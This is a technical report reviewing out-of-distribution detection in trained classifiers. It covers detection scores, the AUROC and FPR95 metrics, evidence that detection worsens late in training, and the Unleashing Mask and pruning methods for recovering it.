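# Recovering out-of-distribution detection in trained classifiers with in-distribution data

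## How a classifier is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it will give one of those ten labels to any image, even a picture of an apple. A detector added to the network should flag the apple but not pictures of trucks, so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can handle the flagged images.

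Inputs from the training classes and the training source are in-distribution (ID). In this report, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not one of the training classes. Blur or bad lighting does not make an input OOD in this sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photo of a dog as a dog that the classifier should still recognise.

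How hard detection is depends on the unfamiliar inputs. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defines near-OOD datasets as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as also differing in the kind of image. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. They could not separate the groups by meaning for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they used how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet partly because the groups were defined that way, whereas for CIFAR-10 the same result is an empirical finding.

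Ordinary training does not prepare a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. The usual loss for a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training uses only ID examples, and the probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so there is no output for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the top probability averaged 91%. Yet a randomly chosen digit received a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The top probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence, but it can still be used to rank inputs, and detection relies on that ranking. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, point to this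 mismatch between the goals of training and detection, and report that detection can worsen as training continues.

### From input to decision

Take one input $x$. The network's hidden layers turn it into a vector of features $h(x)$, the activations of the last hidden layer. The output layer, a linear map, then computes one logit per class:

$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias for class $c$. A detection score $S(x)$ condenses the logits, the features or both into a single number, by convention higher for ID inputs. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. One usually sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which takes no OOD data. Five scores recur throughout the literature.

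The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The maximum logit score skips the conversion to probabilities:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x)$$

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for using the maximum logit because large datasets contain many classes that look alike. Suppose a familiar dog photograph yields the logits (8, 8, 0) because two breeds fit it equally well. Its top probability is only about 0.5, which makes it look unfamiliar, but its maximum logit is still 8. On CIFAR-10 the two scores performed almost equally well, but for a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using the maximum logit raised the chance that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input from 76.0%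 to 85.8% on average.

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They defined an energy that is low for in-distribution inputs and negated it to get the detection score. This score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus the logarithm of the number of classes, and it nearly equals the maximum logit when one logit is much larger than the others.

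A small example shows what the conversion to probabilities throws away. Let one input have logits (8, 1, 0) and another (3, −4, −5). The second vector is the first with 5 subtracted from every entry, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Both inputs therefore have the same top probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7} + e^{-8}} \approx 0.999$$

Their energy scores, however, are about 8.0 and 3.0. The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. In a real example they give from a CIFAR-10 network, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

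Training for classification does not fix the level of the energy score, which limits their claim that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is under the training distribution. If the first class is correct, both vectors in the example incur exactly the same training loss. Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits never changes the loss, and that amount can differ from input to input. Training does tend to raise the score on training data as a by-product, since each update pushes the correct logit up and the others down.

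The logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually differ in shape rather than by a uniform shift. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the average logit is often similar for the two, but ID inputs have a higher maximum, while OOD inputs have a flatter profile with higher logits for the classes not predicted. Under the energy score, raising those other logits makes an input look more familiar, which is a reason to doubt that the score is the best summary of the logits.

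The remaining two scores bypass the output layer. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread that the training features show in each direction:

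$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on trained networks, and the features of the individual classes failed a standard test of normality. Their own score does without it. They rescale every feature vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, store the rescaled vectors of the training set, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest stored vector $z_{(k)}$:

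$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

### Two measures that can disagree

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold and FPR95 covers only one, a change to a detector can improve FPR95 but worsen AUROC.

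Suppose 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs receive the scores below. In both rows, a threshold of 4 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs (95%).

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eighteen at 9, one at 4, one at 1 | five at 5, five at 2 | 50% | 92.5% |
| B | eighteen at 9, one at 4, one at 1 | two at 10, eight at 2 | 20% | 76% |

Detector B accepts two OOD inputs, while detector A accepts five. But B scores both of its two above all 20 ID inputs, so it gets all 20 comparisons wrong for each. A scores its five below most of the ID inputs, and a slightly stricter threshold would reject them.

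FPR95 and AUROC can also rank real detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced the maximum softmax probability with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 on house numbers improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%. Sun and colleagues compared four of the scores on a single CIFAR-10 network, averaging over five OOD datasets. Energy and Mahalanobis both had an FPR95 of about 38%, but their AUROCs were 93.1% and 86.5%, respectively. The FPR95 for Mahalanobis ranged from 9% on house numbers to 84% on photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour score had the best average FPR95 (29.2%) and AUROC (94.6%), and the maximum softmax probability had the worst FPR95 (57.7%).

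Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD inputs as the positive class. Their false positive rate is therefore the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. It should not be compared directly with the similarly named rate in papers that treat ID inputs as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### Where the signal can disappear

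A classifier can lose the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs at three points between the input and the decision. For example, if the hidden layers map an apple and a truck to the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

The features may contain a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the output layer discards. The CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues has 512 features and ten logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An OOD input that is unusual only in those directions has ordinary logits. Out of a related concern, Lee and colleagues called the output space "label-overfitted" and computed their score from the features instead.

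The last step is to choose a score, which loses some information because a single number cannot keep everything in the logits. For example, the logit vectors (8, 1, 0) and (3, −4, −5) differ by 5 in every entry, so softmax gives them the same probabilities, and a score computed from those probabilities cannot distinguish them.

Running several scores on the same network helps locate where the signal that separates ID from OOD inputs is lost. If the nearest-neighbour score separates them and the energy score does not, the features still hold the signal. Failure of a feature-based score is weaker evidence that the features have lost it, because such a score can also fail through a bad assumption, such as that the features are Gaussian. The remedies act on different parts of the network. Making a network forget late-learned examples can change the features, refitting the output layer or masking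 its weights changes how features become logits, and clipping or rescaling activations changes what the output layer receives.

### What "using only ID data" permits

Under this restriction, a method may use the trained network and its training data in any way. It can compute class means, store features, measure how much each weight contributes on training inputs, retrain some or all of the layers, and set the threshold on held-out ID inputs. It can use OOD inputs only for the final evaluation.

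Most methods also have settings to choose, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score or the share of weights to mask, and researchers often use more than ID data to choose them. Picking the value that best separates ID inputs from a set of outliers uses information about outliers, even if the network never trained on them. The result then depends partly on how closely later outliers resemble those used for tuning. In their paper on the maximum logit, Hendrycks and colleagues objected that much earlier work tuned on the same type of anomaly that appeared in the test.

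Lee and colleagues measured how much tuning on OOD data improves detection. Their full method combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers and slightly perturbs each input, so it has several settings to tune. They first tuned these on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset under test. They then tuned them again without OOD data, using adversarial examples (ID images altered slightly to mislead the network) as stand-ins. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, this change reduced the share of scene photographs from the LSUN dataset that the detector caught from 90.9% to 56.6% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 98.9% to 98.1% for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10. Tuning on OOD data can thus make a negligible difference or account for much of a method's success, and readers cannot tell which from the published score alone.

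Current benchmarks tune on OOD data kept separate from the test set. Zhang and colleagues use an OOD validation set whose classes do not overlap with those of the test set, and they also use validation data to select the best stage of training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compare 21 post-hoc detectors, which are added to a trained network without retraining it. They describe these detectors as needing no OOD samples, yet choose settings on a validation set that contains both ID and OOD images. This is fairer than tuning on the test outliers, but it still uses more than ID data.

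Outlier exposure trains a classifier on a separate collection of outlier images alongside the ID data. An added loss term pushes the classifier towards predicting equal probabilities for all classes on the outliers. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) report that for CIFAR-10 this raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8%, on test outliers from datasets not used in training.

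## Detection that peaks before training ends

Post-hoc detectors usually take a network from the end of training, when its accuracy is at or near its highest. Zhu and colleagues checked whether detection is also best at that point. They trained a DenseNet-101, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed FPR95 under the energy score during training. On the three OOD datasets they tracked, FPR95 improved until around epoch 60 and then got worse, while test accuracy and test loss kept improving over the final 40 epochs.

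Between epochs 60 and 100, energy scores rose for both ID and OOD images. The overlap between the two groups also grew, so more OOD images scored above the threshold and passed as ID. An equal rise in both groups would not have had this effect, because the threshold moves with the ID scores.

The pattern also appeared in a second architecture, a wide residual network called WRN-40-4, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Zhu and colleagues tried four schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights: a smooth cosine-shaped decline, a piecewise linear decline, a small cut every 10 epochs and a tenfold cut every 30 epochs. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset as OOD inputs, detection was better partway through training than at the end under all four schedules, by both AUROC and FPR95. A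 particular cut in the learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the later decline.

They write that such a stage always exists, but they tested this on only two architectures and two closely related sets of small images, which is thin support for "always". For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained network and did not follow its training. The claim also compares stages in the training of a single network, so more accurate networks could still tend to detect out-of-distribution inputs better than less accurate ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that this tendency reversed among the most accurate of their ImageNet networks.

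### Is this overfitting?

In ordinary overfitting, training loss keeps falling while test loss, measured on new data from the same classes, starts to rise. Zhu and colleagues saw no such rise, so a developer who watched only the test loss would have had no reason to stop at epoch 60.

They also tried three usual remedies for overfitting: keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, strengthening weight decay, and adding dropout. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, which they normally set to 0.0001. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The table gives FPR95 under the energy score on CIFAR-10, with classification accuracy in brackets.

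| Training | DenseNet-101 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3% (93.7%) | 58.5% (93.9%) |
| Stop at best accuracy | 37.8% (93.7%) | 67.6% (94.0%) |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 47.6% (92.1%) | 50.2% (93.2%) |
| Dropout 0.4 | 68.2% (82.6%) | 51.1% (94.2%) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of these remedies do little for detection. The DenseNet results support this, but on WRN-40-4 weight decay and dropout cut FPR95 by 7 to 8 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The argument that overfitting does not explain the decline in detection therefore rests on the test loss. In WRN-40-4, whatever weight decay and dropout suppress may well contribute to poor detection.

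### Atypical images as the cause

The explanation that Zhu and colleagues offer starts from earlier research, which found that networks tend to learn typical examples of a class before unusual ones. By epoch 60, the training loss on CIFAR-10 is already small. To see which images the network still got wrong, they computed a margin for each one, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

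$$m(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The misclassified images lay close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence was low, and many looked unusual for their class. After epoch 60, the network gradually fit these images, and the feature vectors became more scattered. To correctly classify an oddly cropped bird against a cluttered background, for example, the network may have to rely on shapes or textures that most birds lack but some OOD images contain. Those OOD images would then also receive higher logits.

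The evidence for the order of learning is fairly direct. The evidence linking it to detection is weaker, because it rests on two changes that occur over the same epochs, and other things also change after epoch 60. For example, the network can lower the loss further by widening the gap between the logits on tens of thousands of typical images that it already classifies correctly. That could raise the scores of OOD images even if the training set contained no atypical ones.

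Zhu and colleagues therefore separated the two kinds of image. They computed the epoch-60 network's loss on each training image and used the losses to pick a typical and an atypical set of equal size. With 200 images per set on CIFAR-10, the network classified all of the typical images correctly but only 3.5% of the atypical ones. They then continued training on each set separately. The table shows FPR95 after this training for the smallest and largest sets.

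| ID data and network | Images per set | After atypical images | After typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 200 | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 500 | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 200 | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 500 | 66.8% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 500 | 80.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | 500 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
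| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | 1,000 | 86.9% | 80.0% |

FPR95 was lower after training on typical images than on atypical ones in all 12 comparisons, including those with the middle-sized sets. The gap ranged from half a point to more than 14 points. This is reasonable evidence that, from the same starting point, training on atypical images harms detection more than training on typical ones.

The tuning experiment does not establish that atypical images cause the decline in ordinary training. Both tuned versions did much worse than the fully trained DenseNet-101 in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results, which has an average FPR95 of 42.7%. Training on a few hundred images therefore seems to have worsened detection regardless of which images were used. The atypical images also had high losses and so produced larger updates at first, and the size of the change to the weights could matter as much as the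 content of the images.

A more direct test would continue training from epoch 60 to epoch 100 on all the training images except the atypical ones, and compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random images. If only the first run avoided the decline, the explanation would be much stronger. The forgetting method that Zhu and colleagues built on their observation instead makes a finished network unlearn atypical images.

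### Does the theorem explain the decline?

Zhu and colleagues also give a theorem about a simplified detector. Feature vectors of ID inputs form a Gaussian cloud centred on $\mu$, and those of outliers form a cloud centred on $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $\theta^\top x > 0$. It obtains $\theta$ from $n_1$ ID samples and $n_2$ outliers:

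$$\theta = \frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} x_i^{\text{in}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n_2} x_i^{\text{out}}\right)$$

An outlier from the second cloud passes as ID with probability

$$\Pr\left(Z > r\right), \qquad r = \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A larger $r$ thus means better detection. The theorem states that, with high probability,

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\Delta}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

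Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of samples, and $\Delta$ stands for the paper's term $|\alpha-\delta^*|+\epsilon$. A smaller $\Delta$ raises the guaranteed minimum for $r$, and Zhu and colleagues argue that forgetting atypical images makes $\Delta$ smaller.

The model itself contains no atypical images and no training over time, since every ID sample comes from the same cloud. Both enter through two assumptions. Assumption B.1 deals with the fact that the real classifier never saw an outlier. It treats the classifier's ability to detect OOD inputs as if it came from training on an imaginary set of outliers. Assumption B.2 limits how far these imaginary outliers lie from the detector's boundary, and it ties that limit, $\Delta$, to how the network has fitted the ID data. In the proof, B.2 becomes a bound on the average size of $x^\top\mu$ for the imaginary outliers:

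$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i^\top \mu| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\Delta$$

The right-hand side of this inequality then appears unchanged in the numerator of the theorem. Zhu and colleagues never derive the claim that fitting atypical images makes $\Delta$ larger. They justify B.2 by noting that the network grows more confident on OOD inputs during training, which is part of what the theorem should explain. The theorem therefore assumes the link between memorisation and worse detection.

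The bound is also weak under the proof's own assumptions. Take $\sigma = 1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$, which puts the clouds far apart, as the proof requires. The numerator is then about $100 - 31.6 - \Delta/2$, which is positive only if $\Delta$ is below about 137. But outliers drawn from the cloud around $-\mu$ have an average $|x^\top\mu|$ of about 100, so $\Delta$ must be at least 200 and the numerator is negative. A negative minimum for $r$ does not rule out a detector that accepts more than half of all outliers. The bound is informative only if the imaginary outliers lie much closer to the boundary than those drawn from the stated cloud. Even then, a higher guaranteed minimum for $r$ does not show that $r$ itself is higher.

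### Longer fine-tuning in text classifiers

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) present evidence of a similar decline in text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on two sentiment datasets, a topic dataset and a dataset of questions. They saved each network after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps, repeated the procedure with three random seeds, and tested detection on texts from other datasets.

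The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss had still not risen by 20,000. Detection nevertheless got worse with longer fine-tuning for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC, and Colombo and colleagues recommend early stopping to preserve detection.

One of the scores that deteriorated was TRUSTED, the paper's own detector. It averages a text's representations over all the layers of the network, then measures how centrally the result lies among the training texts of the predicted class. It does not use the logits to measure how familiar a text is, and it does not assume that features are Gaussian. Its decline suggests that fine-tuning hurts detection partly by changing the hidden representations, not only through the output layer.

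The study gives less evidence about why detection declines, because Colombo and colleagues did not separate typical from atypical texts. Fine-tuning a pretrained model could also hurt detection by overwriting general knowledge of language, which cannot happen to a DenseNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The two declines may therefore have different causes.

### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

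In *Average of Pruning* (2023), a separate group, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, tracked a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, as it trained on CIFAR-10. They used scene photographs from LSUN as OOD inputs. At first, training and test error fell and AUROC rose. As training error approached zero, test error continued to fall but AUROC dropped. Towards the end, accuracy barely changed, while AUROC varied sharply between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the network).

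They call the drop in AUROC "overfitting", although test error was still falling. Their disagreement with Zhu and colleagues here is mostly about the word, since both groups saw detection get worse while classification of new ID images got better.

The late swings in detection performance are harder to reconcile with a single peak. Cheng and colleagues shifted the final weights by small amounts in random directions and found that AUROC and FPR95 changed considerably. The instability remained when they used the energy score or ODIN, a variant of the maximum softmax probability. Two networks that classify equally well can therefore differ in detection just because training stopped at slightly different points.

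Zhu and colleagues compare the best checkpoint with the last one to show how general their finding is. The best checkpoint can never be worse than the last, so some gap will appear even if detection has no trend. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same true FPR95, and the measured values scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will then look about 5.6 points better than the true value on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other in practice, which makes the effect smaller, but a scatter of 3 points is plausible. Across five training runs of the same ResNet-18, Cheng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 35.2% for the energy score, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 42.7% for a standard DenseNet-101 in their main results and 38.3% in their comparison with remedies for overfitting.

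Choosing the checkpoint in hindsight therefore exaggerates how much detection was lost. One could correct for this by choosing the epoch using some runs and OOD datasets and measuring the gain on others.

But noise is unlikely to account for the whole decline. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiments several times, and detection on several OOD datasets worsened over a long stretch of training. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence. They averaged the weights of successive checkpoints, which smoothed out the swings, but the averaged network still lost AUROC as training went on.

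### Averaging and pruning

The averaging is simple. From a chosen epoch $t_0$ onwards, Cheng and colleagues keep a running mean $\bar\theta$ of the network's weights $\theta$ alongside normal training:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\theta_t + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad k = t - t_0$$

Detection uses the averaged weights. This adds negligible overhead and makes the result depend much less on the exact epoch when training stops.

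One method counters the decline itself by removing most of the network's weights. It trains the network, deletes the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, resets the others to the values they had early in training, and trains again. Nine rounds leave roughly a tenth of the weights. This uses only ID data, but it requires training the network many times, so it is not a quick way to repair a finished classifier.

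Their argument for pruning starts with network size. As they widened a residual network, test accuracy rose steadily, but detection AUROC rose and then fell. They suspect that large networks learn many weak features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

A Gaussian model illustrates the idea. In it, each input has one special feature, $x_1$, which averages $+1$ or $-1$ for the two ID classes but 0 for OOD inputs. It also has $d$ common features that average $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ for ID and OOD inputs alike, where $\eta$ is small. The best classifier for the ID classes uses all of them:

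$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

The detector accepts an input as ID if $|f(x)|$ exceeds a fixed threshold. The common features help tell the two classes apart, but they also push the outputs for OOD inputs away from zero. Cheng and colleagues show that as $d$ grows, classification error falls slowly, while the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts rises sharply.

Unlike the theorem about atypical images, this result follows from the optimal classifier, but the fixed threshold exaggerates the effect. With $\eta = 0.01$, as in the paper, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2, going from no common features to 50,000 raises the share of accepted OOD inputs from 5% to 89%. The share of accepted ID inputs also rises, from 16% to 95%. Like the curve for the widened networks, AUROC rises and then falls, but only by a few points, from 63.5% with no common features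 to 66.6% with 10,000 and then 61.3% with 50,000. The model makes it plausible that too many common features harm detection, but it cannot account for a large loss.

The measured gains are larger. The table shows averages over six OOD datasets before and after pruning and averaging.

| Network and ID data | Detection score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 50.0% → 46.0% | 91.6% → 93.3% |
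| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Maximum logit | 35.1% → 25.8% | 92.6% → 95.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 34.4% → 25.3% | 94.4% → 95.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbour | 69.7% → 58.0% | 80.4% → 84.4% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 32.7% → 24.0% | 94.4% → 95.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues removed 80% of the weights in one step. With the energy score, AUROC rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the OOD dataset.

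Most of the improvement in the ResNet-18 came from pruning, which on its own lowered the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 46.2%. Averaging lowered it by only another 0.2 points. In the larger WRN-28-10, pruning lowered it from 46.2% to 41.6%, and averaging lowered it to 37.2%. It also matters which weights are pruned, since deleting random weights made detection worse.

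It is less clear how much of this gain is recovered signal. The late decline shrank as Cheng and colleagues removed more weights, which supports their account. But each pruned network was trained repeatedly, and it may detect out-of-distribution inputs better for reasons unrelated to what the original network lost after its peak.

### Choosing when to stop without OOD data

If an earlier checkpoint detects OOD inputs better than the final one, the simplest remedy is to keep it, but it has to be found without looking at OOD inputs. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which needs only ID data. They trained three architectures on 22 datasets with three random seeds each, and saved every network at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. They then ran 20 post-hoc detectors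 on the resulting 396 classifiers. Almost all of the detectors worked better on the earlier checkpoint.

The checkpoint was chosen by validation accuracy, so the gain does not come from picking the best detection result in hindsight. But 18 of the 22 training sets contained wrong labels, and networks trained on such data tend to memorise the errors late in training and become less accurate on new images. Mislabelled images are an extreme case of the examples a network fits late, so the result is consistent with the explanation based on atypical images. It is weaker evidence about clean data, where accuracy and detection can move in opposite directions.

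In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-10, stopping training at the best accuracy barely improved detection for DenseNet-101 and worsened it for WRN-40-4, raising FPR95 by 9 points. Accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop because it kept improving after detection began to decline. *GradStop* (2024) uses gradients to decide when to stop, without labels or known outliers, but it is designed for networks trained to find outliers in unlabelled data, not for classifiers.

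## Unleashing Mask: making a trained network forget atypical samples

Zhu and colleagues propose Unleashing Mask (UM) for classifiers whose out-of-distribution detection peaked before training ended. UM does not need a saved checkpoint from the earlier stage. It continues training the finished network on the same images, but towards a higher training loss. If the network fitted the atypical images last and least firmly, it should also forget them first.

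### The algorithm

UM has four steps:

1. Draw a random score for every weight in the trained network.
2. In each layer, use the scores to pick a small share of the weights, and set those weights to zero. The share is called the mask ratio here.
3. Run training images through this damaged copy and record its mean loss, $b$.
4. Discard the damaged copy, go back to the original weights, and fine-tune them with $b$ as the target loss.

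Write $\theta^*$ for the trained weights, $m$ for the random mask of zeros and ones, and $L$ for the usual classification loss. The target and the fine-tuning objective are then

$$b = L(m \odot \theta^*), \qquad \tilde L(\theta) = |L(\theta) - b| + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry.

Suppose the damaged copy has a mean loss of 0.6. The finished network fits its training images almost perfectly, so its own loss may be 0.01. The objective is then $|0.01 - 0.6| + 0.6 = 1.19$. If the loss rises to 0.02, the objective falls to 1.18, so minimising the objective pushes the loss up. If the loss overshoots to 0.9, the objective is also 0.9, so the update is ordinary gradient descent and lowers the loss. Fine-tuning therefore holds the loss near 0.6.

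The mask is random, so it does not target particular images. The argument for it is that many weights together support the correct answer on a typical image, while the answer on an atypical image depends on a more fragile combination of weights. Random masking should therefore raise the loss mostly on atypical images, returning the network's loss to roughly what it was before the network fitted them. But masking can also raise the loss on typical images, and the average loss does not separate the two effects.

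*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) provides some independent support for masking every layer instead of only the last few. It reports experiments that rewind individual layers to earlier weights to see which layers hold the memory of atypical CIFAR-10 images. The results suggest that this memory is spread across the network.

Damage also compounds across layers, so a small change in the mask ratio could change $b$ substantially. Deleting a random 1% of the weights in a linear layer shrinks its output by 1% on average. In a plain chain of 100 such layers, the final output would shrink to about 37% of its original size, and deleting 3% per layer would leave about 5%. The real effect in DenseNet-101 will differ because its later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones directly.

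### Flooding with a different target

In *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) introduced the objective used in the last step, calling it "flooding" and $b$ the "flood level". They wanted better accuracy on new ID data and did not study OOD detection. They were concerned that a large network's training loss keeps falling long after the network classifies every training image correctly, making it overconfident.

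Ishida and colleagues use flooding from the start of training, so the loss falls to the flood level and then hovers there. UM starts from a network whose loss is already far below that level, so the loss first has to rise. To choose the flood level $b$, Ishida and colleagues try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, whereas UM takes $b$ from the damaged network.

This difference may explain why flooding improved accuracy in their experiments while UM lowers it. Choosing the flood level by validation accuracy would rule out any level that made the classifier much worse, but the mask has no such safeguard.

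One advantage of flooding over early stopping is that a target loss carries over to a new training run more easily than an epoch number. Ishida and colleagues point out that the best epoch in one run may not be the best in the next, because the path of training depends on the random order of the images.

However, the flooded network never settles, because in practice the objective applies to one batch of images at a time. If two batches have mean losses of 0.4 and 0.8 and the flood level is 0.6, their overall mean is exactly on target, yet the first batch produces a step to raise its loss and the second a step to lower its loss. Ishida and colleagues describe the result as a random walk at a roughly constant loss, and found that it leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Detection may be less stable than the loss in these regions. Cheng and colleagues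 saw AUROC swing between neighbouring checkpoints while accuracy barely changed, and the AUROC of a network fine-tuned with UM could similarly depend on the step at which fine-tuning stops.

### Why no image needs an "atypical" label

The fine-tuning uses only the number $b$ from the mask, not a list of images to forget. Zhu and colleagues' abstract could suggest such a list, because it says that the method uses a mask "to figure out the memorized atypical samples".

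The selection has to come from the loss itself. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the image's loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the correct logit is $p - 1$. When the objective pushes the loss up, each image therefore pushes its own correct logit down with strength $1 - p$:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Push on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
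| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

An image that the network classifies with 90% probability gets a gradient 100 times as large as one at 99.9%. Images near the decision boundary therefore dominate the first steps of gradient ascent, and these are often the atypical ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* found a related pattern in the ordinary training of a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where atypical images contributed about as much to the total gradient as typical ones, although there were far fewer of them.

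The weighting is less helpful once the loss reaches the target. Suppose a network has forgotten 10% of its training images, with a loss of 5.91 on each, and has a loss of 0.01 on the rest. Its mean loss is then 0.6, which is the target. A batch of 100 with 12 forgotten images has a mean loss of about 0.72, so the update lowers the loss and the network begins to relearn them. A batch with only eight has a mean of about 0.48, so the update raises their loss further. The objective controls only the average loss, so it does not keep any particular image learned or forgotten.

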